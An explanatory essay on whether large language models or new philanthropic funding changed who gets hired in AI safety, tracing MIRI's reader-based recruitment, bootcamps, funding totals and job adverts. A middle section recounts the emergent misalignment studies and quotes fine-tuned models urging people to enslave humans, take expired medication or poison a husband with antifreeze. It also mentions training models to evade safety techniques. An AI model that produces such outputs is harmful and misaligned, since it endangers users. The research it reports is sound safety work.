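# Did Large Language Models Change Who Gets Hired in AI Safety?

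## How AI safety groups found researchers before large language models

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it concerns law and policy, and the research and engineering part is called technical AI safety. Alignment is the part of technical AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The fear behind alignment research is that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would pursue them, and that people might then be unable to correct it.

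In the early 2010s, a typical AI safety recruit had read a lot and thought hard about machines that did not yet exist. Most technical employers in the field now look first for people who can run machine-learning experiments.

In the 2010s, safety researchers had little general-purpose AI to study, because each AI program did one job. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, could only play Go. GPT-3, which arrived in 2020, was the first large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) that could attempt a wide range of tasks on request. Some groups, including ones at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran safety experiments on the small learning systems of the 2010s. But much of the thinking about general-purpose AI took the form of essays, forum posts and books that reasoned about future AI without experiments. The best known of the books is *Superintelligence*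 (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Much of this writing came from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning with ideas from probability theory and cognitive psychology. Its main meeting place is LessWrong, a forum that grew from 2009 around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on bias, belief, and why a superhuman AI might be lethal. The essays became a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction also brought in readers who would not have read a book on decision theory.

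### Research without a system to test

Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley and the employer with the closest ties to this community. Its research team grew from three people to six during 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

MIRI's main programme was agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised reasoners and decision-makers without the practical limits of any real computer. *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, by Nate Soares, who took over the running of MIRI in 2015, illustrates one of the problems with a box. A ball enters through one chute, passes through an elaborate contraption, and comes out of one of two others. Standard probability theory can represent the uncertainty of someone who does not know which contraption is inside. But someone who has the complete plans may still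 lack the time or skill to work out where the ball will end up. Soares calls this logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory cannot represent it because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Any real machine faces this problem whenever it has to predict what another program will do.

MIRI's researchers split the problem into two requirements. First, probabilities must respect known logical relations. If A is "this computation outputs a 3" and B is "this computation outputs a 7", then A and B cannot both be true, so even a reasoner who cannot run the computation should have P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. Second, probabilities must reflect observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should come to expect 8s and 3s to be equally common, although nobody had proved that they are. In 2015 MIRI had one algorithm for each requirement,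 but the two seemed incompatible. Its later theory of logical induction satisfied both requirements.

According to MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), the purpose of this work was to clear up confusion about what words like "alignment" mean, so that later developers could see the problem clearly. The work does not tell engineers how to build a safe AI, and MIRI did not claim that it did. Yudkowsky compared the situation to a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it has Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

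On this view, knowledge of existing AI was little help. When a reader of the guide's LessWrong version, *MIRI research guide*, complained that it listed no standard AI textbook, Soares answered with the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on an impossibly powerful computer. Shannon needed computer science and ingenuity for this, but not the tricks of the chess programs of the day. Those tricks became essential over the decades of work that led to a machine able to beat Garry Kasparov. Soares thought alignment hadn't reached that stage yet, but expected that it would.

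The reply did not satisfy everyone. One commenter, who was trying to build a general AI at home, told Soares that MIRI's theory had no bearing on the work. Another objected, with what seems a better argument, that practical research might show that the framework MIRI took for granted was wrong, and that theorists who ignored practice would keep using it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned reviews from eight academics and concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda could do little to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It declined to recommend a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more people.

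### What MIRI asked of recruits

In a careers notice that February, MIRI (2014) sought maths researchers for "Friendly AI theory", its name at the time for this kind of work, and told them to apply for a place at a research workshop instead of applying for the job. Two years later, MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised for a programmer to build theorem provers that can reason about themselves. The work did not involve machine learning. Applicants needed experience of functional programming, a style of coding close to mathematical logic, preferably in languages such as Agda, Coq or Lean.

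MIRI mainly looked for candidates with an interest in its problems and strong talent in mathematics or another quantitative subject. An academic career helped because it teaches more mathematics, but MIRI did not require one. Candidates also did not have to master the whole research guide. It was a better sign if they could understand one problem from the guide well and begin to suggest new approaches to it.

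Soares described two usual routes to a job. A candidate could get to know the staff at a workshop, or could solve an open problem independently and post the result on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site that MIRI launched in 2015. Either way, low-commitment involvement came before any job. People joined a study group, went to a workshop, perhaps did some part-time contract research, and moved to a full-time position if both sides still wanted to.

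MIRI's 2015 hires fit this description well. *Final fundraiser day: Announcing our new team* (2015) introduces Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a doctorate in mathematics and had stood out at a summer programme, then posted a series of results on the forum. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had attended MIRI's earliest workshops and was lead author of a paper from the same line of research. Jessica Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months before joining. MIRI did not select for a background in machine learning, but having one was no obstacle. Taylor had studied the subject at Stanford, and a colleague, Patrick LaVictoire, had practised it in industry.

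Besides ability, MIRI selected for research taste, the ability to choose promising questions without guidance. In 2018, it wrote that it used to need an "extremely close fit" on taste, and that it had only known how to speed up its work with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It was explaining why it could now relax this rule and hire engineers, so it had some reason to overstate the contrast with its earlier hiring. Still, the careers notice and the 2015 hires support its account.

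### From study group to job offer

The easiest way in was MIRIx. In May 2014, MIRI began offering to pay for workshops that mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers organised themselves (MIRI, 2014). A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks and then going out to dinner, or several days of research on a single problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting to give tutorials. Organisers looked for members in university departments, on LessWrong and in local groups from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and who took up AI risk early.

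MIRI sponsored 36 of these events in 2015. Its staff noticed which participants were good, but recruitment was only part of the purpose. The *Alignment Research Field Guide* explains the chapters by comparing the problem to a heavy metal cube that only about ten people can stand around, however many are willing to push. More chapters would let more people work on the problem, and MIRI did not want to be the authority on how they should all think.

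The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops, ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program for MIRI in July 2015. It lasted three weeks and was free to those invited. The organisers announced it on LessWrong at short notice, asked readers to spread the word and interviewed the people who signed up. They set no formal prerequisites but looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge. By 2019 the programme lasted two weeks and combined CFAR's reasoning exercises, an introduction to MIRI's view of the problem and several days of research alongside MIRI's staff.

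Interest grew quickly. MIRI (2018) counted 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, two years before GPT-3. Fewer than one in five of the 2018 applicants got in. But MIRI hired few of these people. The six summer workshops and the fellows programme of 2015 led directly to two job offers, to Bárász and Garrabrant.

In 2018 MIRI and CFAR added a series of workshops for programmers. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day events at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, California, with MIRI paying all costs, including flights from anywhere in the world. Participants came largely from communities whose style of thinking MIRI considered suited to the subject, such as functional programmers. The programme combined CFAR material, forecasting and discussion of where the technical problems lay. By 2019 these workshops were the usual source of MIRI's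 hires and job trials.

Arthur described applying to MIRI in *AIRCS workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. He had done postdoctoral research in logic and automata theory, and had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's fan fiction and then the essays. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, urging software engineers in effective altruism to apply. Arthur took an online programming quiz, had two hour-long calls with a researcher, completed a paid two-day programming task and flew to California for a workshop. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop ended.

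Shlegeris replied publicly that Arthur was smart, a good programmer, and had done well on the task. The problem was "insufficient background in AI safety", which Shlegeris had suspected beforehand and the workshop confirmed. Yet in March 2019 MIRI had added a note to Soares's guide telling software engineers that they could apply without any prior familiarity with its research. One rejection is weak evidence, and Arthur wanted an internship, not a permanent post, but it suggests that familiarity still counted, even for someone who would mainly write code, after MIRI had dropped it as a formal requirement.

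A CFAR organiser told Arthur that there were about nine workshops a year, with some fifteen participants each. The last ones took place in early 2020. The pandemic interrupted them, but CFAR explained in October 2021 that they had not returned mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it had been hiring for. MIRI had mostly stopped recruiting through workshops and no longer had a reason to sponsor them. In June 2022 MIRI added to the research guide that it was doing less hiring, "though not zero hiring", and as of 2023 it had no further workshops planned.

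### Why employers preferred readers

MIRI had a practical reason to want people who knew the conceptual writing, because that writing was the research literature. Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others developed updateless decision theory, a central idea in agent foundations, partly in posts on LessWrong. Soares still listed those posts for newcomers after most of their content had appeared in papers. Newer results appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where MIRI's researchers and collaborators published 139 posts in 2015. Soares warned that these could be opaque, since they were written for readers who already shared the writers' context. Even a gifted mathematician who had read none of this work would have struggled to find out what the open questions were.

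Candidates were also hard to judge. An employer that trains models can check whether a candidate's code works and whether the model improves, but MIRI had no such test. It conceded in 2018 that people had to judge the value of its results mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. When nobody can measure whether an idea is good, an employer relies on people whose judgement it trusts, and shared reading is one way to find them. The reading probably signalled commitment too, because there were so few jobs of this kind that a person who spent unpaid evenings on logical uncertainty was unlikely to be doing it for the career. But a group that hires people who share its taste may also get people who share its mistakes, as the commenter who worried about MIRI's framework had recognised.

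MIRI was an extreme case, and it has since closed its agent foundations team, but comparing its reading list with a current one gives a fair idea of how far the field has moved. Soares started newcomers on set theory, followed by computability, logic and probability, with an introductory machine-learning course further down. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a reading group for beginners, opened its spring 2026 curriculum with neural networks, the transformer design behind today's language models, and backpropagation, the method used to train such networks. Over the same years, most employers went from asking first whether a candidate had absorbed the arguments about future AI to asking first whether the candidate can get an experiment on an existing model to work.

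## The case that language models changed the work and the work changed the hiring

One explanation for the change is that GPT-3 gave safety researchers a general-purpose model to experiment on. More of their work became experimental, so employers looked for people who could run experiments.

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, gave an early version of this explanation in November 2021, in a public appeal for job applicants. Anthropic was then a new AI company, founded by former OpenAI staff who wanted to concentrate on safety. Jones thought that GPT-3, then eighteen months old, might already have some of the faults people feared in later systems, though it was not itself the danger. A fix that worked on GPT-3 might also work on those later systems. "While before we could only make predictions about what might go wrong", Jones wrote, "now we can actually run experiments!"

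In full, the explanation is a chain of five steps:

1. Models appear that can attempt many kinds of task.
2. Researchers can use them to test questions that they could previously only argue about.
3. The daily work becomes building datasets, training and running models, and measuring what they do.
4. This work needs ML engineering, which means writing, running and debugging the code that trains, modifies and tests machine-learning models.
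5. Employers test applicants for that skill and stop expecting years of reading.

Nobody disputes that language models appeared. The claims that they changed AI safety work and that the change in work changed hiring both need a defence. The claim about hiring is the weaker one, because someone still has to decide what an experiment should be about.

### Arguments that became experiments

The field's empirical turn is its move from arguments and mathematics about hypothetical AI to experiments on existing models. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for it in an essay in early 2023. He wrote that alignment was becoming a science with "ML experiments, rather than just thought experiments", which he saw as a great change from five years earlier. His main example was a new method for detecting whether a model is being honest. Its inventors first reasoned about what might still work on a system too capable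 for humans to supervise, which led them to avoid relying on human judgements of the model's answers. They then tested the method on current models. Aschenbrenner had little hope for MIRI's abstract work because "you can't solve alignment utterly disconnected from actual ML systems".

A few months later Aschenbrenner contributed to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a recruitment announcement based on the same view. OpenAI was forming a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and gave itself four years to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and thought researchers could study many parts of it on existing models. It wanted machine-learning experts "even if they're not already working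 on alignment", told people who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch, and did not ask for any earlier interest in the subject.

These two texts are weaker evidence than they look, because Aschenbrenner contributed to both and a company that needs machine-learning experts has good reason to tell them that the problem is theirs to solve. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, took the same side in a 2022 online discussion in which she was not advertising a job. She expected that "the vast majority of technical work needed to reduce AI takeover risk is empirical", whether measured by hours of work or by credit for reducing the danger. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen, with the main exception of work by the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, she noted, was her husband.

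Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought five years of supposedly empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable and had made almost no progress on alignment. Cotra replied that insight was the wrong thing to look for. She argued that if AI companies get good at using one model to find dangerous flaws in another's output, they can catch problems that human reviewers would miss, and somebody has to take the dull first steps. She compared the research to a company's write-up of how it runs performance reviews, which will teach an economist nothing about incentives but may help the company run better.

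They were arguing about whether practice on today's models will help with much stronger ones. The answer matters a great deal for safety but little for explaining hiring, because employers can hire for experiments that turn out to be useless, as long as they believe in them at the time.

The pace of change in the research is less clear. Aschenbrenner complained in 2023 that many of the world's 300 or so alignment researchers were still doing theory with little connection to real models. That was almost three years after GPT-3, so either researchers were slow to change direction or GPT-3 wasn't enough and it took ChatGPT as well. The most cited papers suggest more of a turn to experiments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) picks out four papers as especially influential in defining technical alignment, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four report machine-learning experiments.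 Three used language models, and the other, from 2017, used simpler learning systems. But citation counts favour experiments, because far more researchers work on machine learning than on topics such as logical uncertainty.

AI research as a whole also became more empirical, but that trend seems too small to explain the change in safety research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that purely theoretical papers at five leading AI conferences fell from a peak of 15% in 2015 to 6% in 2024. The decline began well before GPT-3, and it happened because experimental work grew, while the amount of theory did not shrink. At least 85% of the papers at those conferences were empirical throughout the decade, so AI as a whole had much less room to become more empirical than alignment did.

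### One experiment, from dataset to result

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model, training it a little further on a small set of examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to the training.

The group found the effect by accident while studying how well models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In an earlier experiment, the group had fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples did not contain words like "risk", but the models afterwards described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The researchers wondered whether a misaligned model would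 also describe itself as misaligned.

To find out, the researchers needed a flawed model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples they had compiled. Each paired a request for code, such as a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the examples indicated that the code was unsafe.

The new model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected, and rated that code 15 out of 100 for security. It also rated its own alignment 40 out of 100, which made them suspicious. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist in Warsaw who is married to Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The group then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or what it thought of humans. It recommended expired medication and wrote that AI should enslave people. It also suggested muffins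 containing antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband.

A fine-tuned model does not give misaligned answers every time, so the researchers had to sample many answers and count. Clearly misaligned answers made up 20% of the total on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The group then had to find out what in the data caused the misalignment. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described two of the comparisons in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the group trained the model on nearly the same examples with the security holes repaired, the misalignment disappeared. When it kept the holes but had the user ask for them, say for a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared too. So it also mattered that the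 assistant was slipping the bad code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice.

Weaker models showed less of the effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed none unless the researchers asked for code. Evans thinks a weak model may not understand why the behaviour is bad, but says nobody can fully explain the differences. Evans (2025) added in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1.

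Other groups followed within months. Researchers at Imperial College London replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the same three kinds of advice and found rates of 27% to 35%. Each model answered 168 questions eight times, for 1,344 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 27% would be about 2.4 percentage points. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the true margin is wider.

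In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers to train on. Training on the incorrect answers produced misalignment in every subject. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, though in that method a grader scores the model's answers and the model has no example answers to copy.

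Then they compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested whether each one caused the behaviour. To do this, they replaced *h*, the model's internal state at a middle layer, with *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction that corresponds to the feature. A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and weakening them made the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful one corresponded to toxic characters in the training text. Just 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress the misalignment.

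### What a reader could have contributed

The work divides up roughly like this:

| Step | Skills it took | What a reader of conceptual writing could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Research taste, knowledge of how models behave | A good deal |
| Building 6,000 examples | Python, some computer security, data cleaning | Very little |
| Fine-tuning the models | Running training jobs and noticing when they go wrong | Nothing without engineering |
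| Writing the test questions | Imagination about how bad aims would show themselves | A good deal |
| Scoring the answers | A second model as grader, a scoring guide, statistics | The definition of misalignment |
| Designing the comparisons | Experimental design and more data work | The idea of varying what the user wanted |
| Looking inside the model | Linear algebra, large-scale computing | Ideas about what to look for |

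Measuring misalignment requires a definition, and engineering skill can't settle which one to use. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They did not count an answer that only expressed a desire for more power. Someone who learned the field from Bostrom would have objected, because one of the main arguments of *Superintelligence* is that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, even without malice. Either definition is defensible, but they would give different rates of misalignment.

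The experiment had other links to the conceptual tradition. Betley's group adapted its examples from a 2024 dataset by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Hubinger had worked at MIRI and was known for theoretical writing about how a trained system might acquire its own goals. Evans took a first degree in philosophy and mathematics, according to the encyclopedia entry *Owain Evans*, and had worked at the University of Oxford. On paper, his education would have suited MIRI in 2015, but by 2025 he also had years of experience running experiments on language models.

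But nobody reached the result by reasoning. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that predicted it. The group also ran a small survey asking people to guess the outcome, without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. A small survey by the people who made the discovery is weak evidence by itself. The story of the discovery is stronger evidence, because even the researchers who had built the model went looking for napalm first.

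The experiment needed people who could code, to produce the misaligned model, and people interested in whether models understand themselves, because an engineer without that interest might have ignored the 40 out of 100. It needed more of the first kind. One person can think of varying what the user wanted, but then somebody has to build each dataset, train on it several times and score the answers. Other groups can also spend a year or more on one good question, and the OpenAI follow-up alone had nine authors. If a few people can supply questions for many experimenters, most vacancies will be for experimenters, even at an employer that values the questions more.

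### How outsiders could prove themselves

Betley's group used two kinds of access to language models. OpenAI sells access to its models over the internet and lets customers pay to fine-tune them on their own examples, so Truthful AI could fine-tune GPT-4o though it had not built the model and never had a copy. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone can download a model, alter it and look inside.

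Some of these experiments are small enough for a student. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced the effect in open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in one case with a single "rank-1 adapter". With such an adapter, researchers leave a large weight matrix unchanged and train only a correction to it, made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, they train 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

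This changed what an unknown applicant could show an employer. Few people could judge an outsider's answer to one of MIRI's open problems, but a student who reproduces emergent misalignment on a downloaded model can publish code that an employer can run. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, accepts experimental experience from independent research and welcomes self-taught candidates, according to Tech Nation's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

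Anthropic has built a recruitment route around this. Its fellows spend four months on a safety project with a mentor, and Anthropic says they mainly use open models and public interfaces, the same tools that outsiders have. They need no doctorate, publications or earlier machine-learning experience. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised the programme to its students, says the main technical requirement is strong Python. More than 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time.

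There are limits to what an outsider can do. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, which few students could pay themselves. And nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the search through GPT-4o's internal features, because OpenAI does not release that model's weights. Still, cheap access affected hiring in a way that the five steps leave out. Language models created work for engineers and also made it much easier for engineers unknown in the field to prove they could do it.

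### From the work to the interview

Jones tested applicants by asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. Jones liked the test because it was close to the daily work of Anthropic's engineers. Some projects ran to millions of lines of code, and even a first prototype needed serious engineering. Anthropic also wanted more researchers, but Jones wrote that its safety work was "limited by a shortage of great engineers".

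All of Anthropic's engineers had been excellent programmers before they came to AI safety. Jones listed thinking a lot about safety and experience with distributed computing among their common traits, but described both as nice to have. A good programmer who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study. MIRI's literature would be hard to absorb that quickly.

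Later adverts ask for much the same things. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a job training language models to get around the company's own safety techniques, writing scripts that generate test questions, and building tools to measure how well attacks on a model work. It asks for "significant" engineering experience and "some familiarity" with safety research, and all the interviews are in Python. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years of software or machine-learning work and lists safety research experience only as preferred. Truthful AI itself requires experience of machine learning and software engineering but not of safety research, according to an AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

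So employers do screen for engineering, but it is less clear whether they have stopped caring about the reading. To pass the second half of Jones's test, people had to give a nuanced and well-considered answer when asked for their thoughts on AI and the future. That is a much lighter demand than familiarity with logical uncertainty, but a person who had never thought about the subject would probably fail.

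The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert in 2026. Candidates for the scientist role must have worked hands-on with language models, written research code, and have good research taste and the ability to "poke holes in safety claims". Familiarity with the alignment literature counts in their favour but is not required. The institute wants the judgement that MIRI looked for, but no longer assumes that people get it from a particular body of writing.

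Cotra gave a reason to be careful about dropping the reading altogether. She found much empirical safety work less exciting than it could be, partly because the people doing it did not share her view of the problem and worked on difficulties she thought less central. If she was right, an employer that selects only for engineering skill will get well-run experiments on the wrong questions. Google DeepMind's safety team seems to share the worry. It told applicants in 2026 that conceptual arguments about future AI drive much of its work, and that it especially wants people who already believe that advanced AI may come soon and could be catastrophic. It also expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. Interviews that the training programme MATS held with employers suggest that the balance between conceptual understanding and engineering skill varies with the kind of work.

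Adverts are also an imperfect guide to who gets the job, as Arthur's rejection by MIRI suggests. Employers have little reason to ask for something that nearly every applicant already has. If most applicants have taken a course on the arguments for AI risk, employers will ask only for Python in their adverts, even though the course reading still partly determines who gets hired.

DeepMind's hiring for its alignment team in 2022 poses a different problem for the explanation. A reader noticed that several of the team's projects were mainly conceptual, and asked whether its scientists would need practical knowledge of machine learning. The reader was told that they would, and that there would be a coding interview, although excellent past work might make up for a poor one. If hiring simply followed the work, people on conceptual projects would not need to pass a coding test. DeepMind may have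 expected them to move between projects, or it may just give everyone a coding interview.

### What would count against the explanation

This argument could fail if safety groups were already generally short of engineers before GPT-3 came out in May 2020, because GPT-3 could not then have started the shortage. MIRI was recruiting programmers in 2018, and a careers guide for engineers who wanted to work on AI safety appeared the same year. A few early vacancies would matter little, though, since some groups were already running experiments on smaller systems.

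Hiring by employers that never took up experiments is another check. If the work determines the hiring, groups that still do mathematics should still want mathematicians. If these groups began to ask for machine-learning experience at about the same time as everyone else, fashion or funders' wishes would explain the adverts better than the work does.

If language models changed the work and the work then changed the hiring, each organisation's projects should have changed before its vacancies did. If a group instead hired machine-learning researchers while it was still doing theory, and they turned it towards experiments, the hiring changed the work. Anthropic doesn't provide a test of this order, although it supplies the clearest statement of the explanation. Its founders were experimenters from the start, and it lists GPT-3 among the projects its team worked on before the company existed.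 Jones's appeal therefore shows a new employer arriving with different needs, rather than an existing one changing whom it wanted to hire. If most of the change came about that way, it matters a good deal who funded the new employers.

AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies, which allows another check on this explanation. If employers wanted engineers because experiments needed engineering, they should care less about coding skill as AI does more of the coding, and more about who can choose which experiments to run. If they keep testing candidates' own coding exactly as before, the coding test was probably never just about the work, and may have been a convenient way to sort many applications.

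## The case that new money changed the hiring

New employers need funding, and Apollo Research got its starting capital from philanthropists, who had already funded safety research by its founder, Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and studied machine learning to prepare for the field. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, paid him to do safety research alongside his doctorate. He then paused the doctorate, spent early 2023 at the training programme MATS, and concluded that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. The grant settled his worry about whether the move was financially responsible. "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", he says.

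Bergal (2026) tells Hobbhahn's story and eight others in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works for the funder that supports MATS and admits to some cherry-picking. But Hobbhahn's case is a clear example of philanthropists' money helping a machine-learning student become an employer, who then needed to hire experimenters.

According to the funding explanation, something like this happened across the field. In the 2010s, one decision by Open Philanthropy could determine whether MIRI hired four to six more people, and MIRI could fill so few posts with people it had met at workshops. An employer with fifty vacancies doesn't know enough people to fill them, so it has to advertise and use a test that a stranger can pass, such as a coding interview. The same donors can also pay for the computing that experiments use and for courses that teach programmers machine learning.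 On this account, language models gave researchers something to study, but salaries turned that study into a profession, and employers stopped recruiting among readers because they had the money to look elsewhere.

### How much money there was

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work and has supported work on AI risk since 2015. The annual totals below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Field-building is paid work to recruit and train people for AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, existed for less than a year.

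| Period | Funder | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February to mid-June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $20 million | 76 grants and investments in AI, out of $132 million for all causes |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building, with $46 million for technical research |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | The same areas, with $157 million for technical research |
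| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | The same areas, with $352 million committed in August alone |

In 2025 Coefficient spent about as much on finding and training people as on technical research. Bergal says its capacity-building team gave more than $150 million that year, mostly for AI.

Other philanthropists gave much less. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Longview Philanthropy at $60 million for 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million. The seven other funders with any giving that year gave a combined $154 million or so, less than half of Coefficient's total. Many of these figures are guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice.

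Nobody outside the AI companies seems to know what they spend on their safety teams, and it could easily be more than all of this. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in the 2025 letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big companies. Fifty people earning $1 million a year would cost more than Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024. OpenAI did not give a dollar value for the computing power it promised its Superalignment team.

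### What the money bought

MATS began as a side project. In 2019 some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy gave them $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife joined the staff in December 2025, counts it among Coefficient's best early grants.

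The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the training's effect than it seems, because a programme that turns away at least 93 of every 100 applicants can pick people who would have found jobs in the field anyway. Still, MATS gives participants time, a mentor and a piece of finished research that an employer who has never met them can judge.

Early MATS, whose full name was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, taught theory as well as experiments. Ryan Kidd, who now directs it, came through the pilot programme. He began in its online reading group, which covered conceptual writers such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, and then worked under John Wentworth, a theorist. Someone therefore has to choose whether a funded programme teaches theory or engineering.

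At Redwood Research, a technical safety lab in Berkeley, the emphasis was on engineering. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, had earlier recruited programmers for MIRI. The lab ran a machine-learning bootcamp called MLAB and another, REMIX, on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. Max Nadeau, who had learned practical machine-learning skills at Harvard, was offered a teaching assistant position at a Redwood bootcamp and had three weeks to learn the material. He expected to spend three days in the Bay Area but stayed for six weeks, and the work led to an internship. Gabriel Wu attended REMIX while a student at Harvard, later worked with the Alignment Research Center and eventually joined OpenAI's alignment staff.

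The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) has the same purpose. Open Philanthropy recommended £245,895 for it in July 2024 and £845,790 six months later. The grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes the aim as "upskilling in ML engineering" for technical alignment jobs, so the funder was paying specifically for people who could do the engineering.

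BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, works on a larger scale with a staff of seven. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, which would make BlueDot responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% was not measured, but using it is more honest than crediting BlueDot with all 1,000.

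Money also paid for computing, which may be the strongest part of the funding explanation. A mathematician working on logical uncertainty needs little funding beyond a salary, but an experimenter also needs access to models, rented processors and often data that other people have to produce. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for more computing and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people, and it recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Without such funding, language models might have produced a field of students running small experiments on downloaded models, with few jobs available to them.

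The money did less to end recruitment through personal contacts. Nadeau got his start at the bootcamp by talking to someone at a retreat. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, thinks he probably got the job because of a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub, though he did MATS in between. Sixty of the FTX Future Fund's 76 AI grants came from "regrantors", people the fund had given their own budgets so that they could use their local knowledge and contacts. Funders in a hurry may rely on personal networks more than funders with little money do.

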